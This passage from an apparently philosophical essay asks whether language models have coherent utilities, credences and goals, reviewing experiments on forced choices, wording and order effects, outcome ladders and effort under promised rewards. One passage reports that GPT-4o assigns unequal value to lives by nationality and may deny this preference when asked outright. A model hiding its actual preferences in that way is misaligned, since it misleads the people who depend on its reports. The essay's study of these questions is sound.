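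Models that did better on a general knowledge test also fitted this formula better. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes violated transitivity. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes, including when no probabilities were stated, as with a Democrat winning the 2028 election. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60 per cent of the time.

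Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from curves fitted to many choices that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. They add that the model may deny this preference if asked outright. An interpretationist has to explain both the choices and any such denial.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from the network's activity as it processed the outcome's description. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. These networks therefore contain, in a fairly simple form, the information needed to rank the outcomes. But the probes don't show that this information guides the choice. A network that has learned which events people welcome would contain similar information even if it chose in some other way.

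### Wording, order and better versions of the same outcome

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the questions affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and inserted long passages of code. The utilities stayed highly correlated throughout.

The order of the options sometimes changed GPT-4o's choice. Offered $3,000 or a car, it picked whichever was labelled A, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking A is how the model expresses indifference. As support, they show that averaging over both orders makes a utility function fit much better.

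A simple bias toward one label would produce the same results. Suppose GPT-4o's utility for the car is 0.3 higher than its utility for $3,000, and labeling either option A adds 0.5 to that option. GPT-4o will then pick the car by a margin of 0.8 when the car is A, and the money by a margin of 0.2 when the money is A. Averaging the two choices cancels the label's effect and improves the fit, but it records indifference where there was a slight preference for the car. Like the bag by Ana's door, the label would then be a cause of choice that the fitted utilities leave out.

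Other studies found greater instability. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) retested earlier findings about whether models would sacrifice one person to save several. It used reworded and reordered questions with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3 and o3-mini, and found effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raised similar doubts about surveys of models' cultural values, because researchers often assume without checking that the answers reflect the model and not the survey's design. Correlations across 500 outcomes can be high even if answers to particular questions, especially close ones, change greatly.

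A good fit is also less impressive than it seems, for a mathematical reason. A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model must answer with a single word, this conversion is exactly the common model of choice in which the odds of picking A over B depend on the difference in utility, with the scores as utilities. So a network automatically has "utilities" on any single question. A more informative test is whether an option keeps its utility when the question changes. The models behaved like textbook rational agents on economic content, but the paper distinguishes this coherence from being unaffected by economically irrelevant features. Its method can recover utilities that a model does have. The researchers trained an open-source model to have one of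 two known attitudes to risk, and the method recovered each attitude from choices that the training hadn't covered.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the utilities on new outcomes. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. A ladder of this kind might run from a drug that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. They compared all seven versions with 30 unrelated statements, asking each question 20 times. If a model prefers a treatment to some other outcome, it should also prefer a better treatment to that outcome. They therefore counted how often the share of choices for the ladder's outcome never fell from one step to the next:

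| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When Ajayi and colleagues asked these models to directly compare two versions from the same ladder, the models picked the better one at least 94 per cent of the time. So a model could prefer the cure to the slight relief, but still choose the relief over some unrelated outcome and that outcome over the cure. Coherence didn't rise steadily with size, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns. Letting a model reason before answering usually helped, though not with GLM-4.5.

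A curve fails the test if it dips by a single choice in 20, so a model with slightly noisy utilities would often fail, but a completely flat curve passes. Opus 4.6 got the highest score partly because its curves were unusually flat. With reasoning on, only 58 per cent of them showed a statistically reliable trend, compared with 86 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning off, which scored far lower. Flat curves can be sensible, since a cure and a milder treatment might both be better than a kayak, but they provide little evidence that a model's preferences track how good an outcome is.

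Across all the models, an outcome's place on its ladder helped predict choices the researchers had held back. The results therefore fit a rough sensitivity to better and worse outcomes more closely than they fit a stable ranking or random answers.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that models' numerical judgements of what things are worth also don't fit one stable utility in dollars. To be consistent, a model that values a laptop at $900 and a tablet at $400 should put the difference at $500, and the models' answers didn't fit together in this way. But the models were estimating someone else's preferences from a description, so the result is better evidence about how well they estimate other people's utilities than about any utilities of their own.

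### Preferences that don't motivate

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models try harder to get what they strongly prefer, as people usually do. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure on DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-back choices on average, so that part of the original study replicated well.

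They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The instructions promised that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which was sometimes one the model ranked highly and sometimes one it ranked low. A panel of other language models compared the resulting texts without seeing the promises:

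| Comparison | How often the panel preferred the text named first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could write better when told to, and the panel could detect the improvement. But promising the models an outcome they ranked highly made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

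This result doesn't refute decision theory as a description of the models, because the effort a reward justifies also depends on credence. If a model had a credence of 0.01 that the sponsor would keep its promise, and the outcomes differed by 2 units of utility, winning for the better outcome would be worth only 0.02 units more than winning for the worse one. The models' weaker work for harmful causes suggests that they didn't entirely ignore the promises, though training against harmful requests could explain that without any utilities. A model might also aim to do its best whatever the reward, as a conscientious translator would. All these explanations attribute to the model some attitude that the forced choices didn't reveal.

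### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues offer a way to score how well a goal predicts behaviour in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They start with a proposed utility function. For each average utility that a system could achieve, they find the most random way of choosing that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the system beyond how well it does. The system's score is the accuracy of the best of these predictions. For one choice among *n* options, we can write it as

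score = the largest value of Σ π(*a*) × [log *p*(*a*) − log(1/*n*)]

where π(*a*) is how often the system picks option *a*, *p*(*a*) is the predicted frequency, and the sum covers all the options.

Suppose a device can go left for a utility of 0 or right for a utility of 1. If it goes right 90 per cent of the time, the best predicted probability of its going right is also 90 per cent, and the score is about 0.53 bits, using logarithms to base 2. A device that goes each way half the time scores 0, and one that always goes right scores 1. But a device that always goes left also scores 1, because 0 is also an average utility it could achieve. A high score therefore shows that behaviour depends on the proposed utility, but not that the system pursues it. Someone who can choose the utility function after watching the device can also give any perfectly regular device a perfect score.

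*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition and argues that neither watching behaviour nor probing for goals can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong if researchers fix the utility function and the options in advance, as Zhou and Ackerman did. If we treat each of their comparisons as a choice between two options, the fitted utilities would score roughly 0.7 bits on the forced choices and less than 0.001 bits on the quality of the writing. These scores are meaningful, but they describe a model in a particular setting, so they don't give a single figure for how goal-directed the model is.

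### Network, conversation or character

To ascribe utilities to a machine, we also have to say what has them. One network can hold millions of conversations at once and portray different characters in them. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular politician, the fitted utilities changed with the name. The utilities fitted to the model as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those fitted to it as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those fitted to it as Donald Trump. If the network is the agent, either it has no single set of utilities or its own utilities differ from the ones that guide these answers.

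Goldstein and Lederman treat each conversation as a separate agent. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly thinks we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if an interpretationist would say it has a belief, so we can use the term to explain behaviour without settling whether interpretationism is true.

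Whether the agent is the network or each conversation affects what the experiments measure. Suppose a researcher asks three questions in three new conversations, and the answers are kayak over parrot, parrot over horse, and horse over kayak. If the network is the agent, its preferences form a cycle. If each conversation is a separate agent, three agents have one preference each and none is inconsistent. On the second view, consistent answers across conversations would show that many short-lived agents are alike. Asking every question in one conversation would solve this problem, but the model could then copy its earlier answers.

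If the agent is a character, it can last for many conversations, but a user can replace it by typing one sentence. The most stable candidate is the assistant that developers train a chatbot to portray, which is also what most users mean when they ask what the chatbot thinks.

### A population for a machine

Lewis interpreted a defective calculator's states by what those states typically do in other calculators of the same model. This works because each calculator can break in its own way. But copies of a language model have identical weights, so any peculiarity in one appears in all of them and counts as typical.

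Other language models are also a poor population, because the same pattern of activity can mean different things in different networks. Humans are worse, since no human brain is ever in the state in question. The most workable population is probably the set of conversations that one network could have, because the same internal state can recur in many of them. But whether a state typically plays the role of a credence then depends on which conversations are included. For example, a state might guide advice about the weather in 90 per cent of conversations with customers but in only 10 per cent of researchers' tests.

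A theorist could treat the conversations that the developers trained the network for as the typical cases, which would be like judging a calculator by its intended use. This excludes strange tests but makes the answer depend on the developers' aims. The theorist could instead ignore typical cases and ask what the state does in the current conversation. That would be simpler, but a chatbot that failed to act on a belief even once might then not count as having it.

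### Coherence from human writing

A model could also make coherent choices merely because people write coherently about what is good and bad. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, and suggest that overlapping training texts are a major reason. Ajayi and colleagues tested a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text. Its choices showed a reliable trend along the ladders 87 per cent of the time, although only 10 per cent of its curves never dipped. Averaged across models, coherence was lowest for personal freedom and religion, subjects on which human authors disagree.

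These findings are evidence of where the preferences came from, but a copied preference can still be real, as when children learn from other people what to want. The more serious worry is that the model copied people's choices but not the process behind them. Ana avoids getting soaked because it is cold and unpleasant, whereas a model might rank getting soaked low only because people complain about it in print. Zhou and Ackerman's results are what we would expect if the models had learned which outcomes people call better but not to work toward those outcomes.

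Predicting text well may, however, require more than memorised opinions. If a story describes Lou leaving lunch in the office freezer and Syd secretly swapping it for something else, a network has to keep track of what Lou still believes to continue the story well. A network that does this has a state that works like a belief, at least while it portrays Lou. Lederman and Mahowald consider the view that language models only pass on human content, as photocopiers do. They defend this view for much of what models write, including new sentences, but think it has trouble explaining how a model can refer to something new. For example, if a chatbot makes a plan for Ana's party and invents a name for it, no human author has already given that name a meaning.

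### What each standard concludes

A theorist who requires only fit and one who also requires matching inner causes would read these results differently:

| Result | If fit is enough | If inner causes must match |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choices fit a ranking | The models have utilities for these outcomes | Undecided, since other processes could give the same answers |
| Probes predict the ranking | Makes no difference | The information is there, but may not be what guides the choice |
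| Better versions of an outcome sometimes do worse | The utilities fit only roughly | Either the utilities are noisy or something else also affects the choice |
| High-ranked rewards don't improve writing | The ranking has to be combined with other attitudes, or it covers only forced choices | No sign that one state guides both choosing and working |

On the fit standard, the case for some utilities is fairly good if we ascribe them only for a certain range of questions and don't expect much precision. An interpretationist who has to explain everything a chatbot does might do better to ascribe a desire to answer helpfully, and treat the forced choices as its answers to an odd question. The case for credences is weaker. The gambles without stated probabilities suggest larger models take likelihood into account, but as with Ana's two tables, different credences can fit the same choices if the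 utilities also differ.

On the stricter standard, the studies of utilities leave the question open. Mazeika and colleagues changed Llama 3.1 8B's preferences by retraining it on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, but retraining can alter many parts of a network at once. A more informative experiment would raise the internal activity that predicts how highly a model ranks an outcome, for one outcome only, and change nothing else. If the activity is a utility, the model should choose that outcome more often, accept worse odds of getting it and, if it believes the sponsor's promise, perhaps write a better essay to win it.
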